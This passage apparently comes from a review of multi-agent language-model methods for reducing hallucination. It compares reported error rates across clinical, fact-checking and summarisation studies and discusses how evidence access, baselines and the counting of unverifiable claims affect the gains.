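| *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* | Multi-agent framework for stroke cases | Standalone model | Hallucination from 33.6% to 20.6% | Several agents instead of one |
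| *FactReview* | Review that runs the paper's code | Same review without running it | False support from 8.0% to 6.5% | Running and repairing code |
| *Beyond Self-Critique* | Advocate, Skeptic and Arbitrator | Single critic | Hallucination from 25.9% to 21.7%, not significant | 8.3 calls on average |

Access to evidence probably explains much of the variation. PTAH's verifier sent agents back to search, and FactReview ran code. In VeriSim, the patient simulator, a verifier with a medical knowledge base lowered the hallucination rate much further than one with only a prompt. The program that removed most of the planted errors from financial reports at every handoff also had reference figures. The clinical teams that made things worse had no new evidence to consult. Summaries are a partial exception, because the writer already had the source and a second, more structured reading of it still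 helped.

The size of the reported gain also depends on the baseline. PTAH's gain is 57 points over the same team without a verifier but 27 over the best single agent. For interview summaries, the full method's gain is 8.0 points over the original and 3.2 over one model following the same steps. Each larger figure includes the effects of searching, revising or dividing the work, which a single agent could also do.

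Results also depend on how well the reviser uses criticism. The same verifier could look useful when GPT-5.4 mini revises the output but useless when Llama 3.2 3B does.

Studies differ in how they treat unverifiable claims, which no source can confirm or refute. When DeepSeek answered the exam questions as a panel, the share of claims that a reference refuted fell from 5.6% to 4.9%, but the unverifiable share rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. The panel is therefore an improvement if only refuted claims count as hallucinations, but if both kinds count, the hallucination rate rises from 20.3% to 22.3%. Some of the unverifiable claims may be true, but determining how many would require a better medical library.
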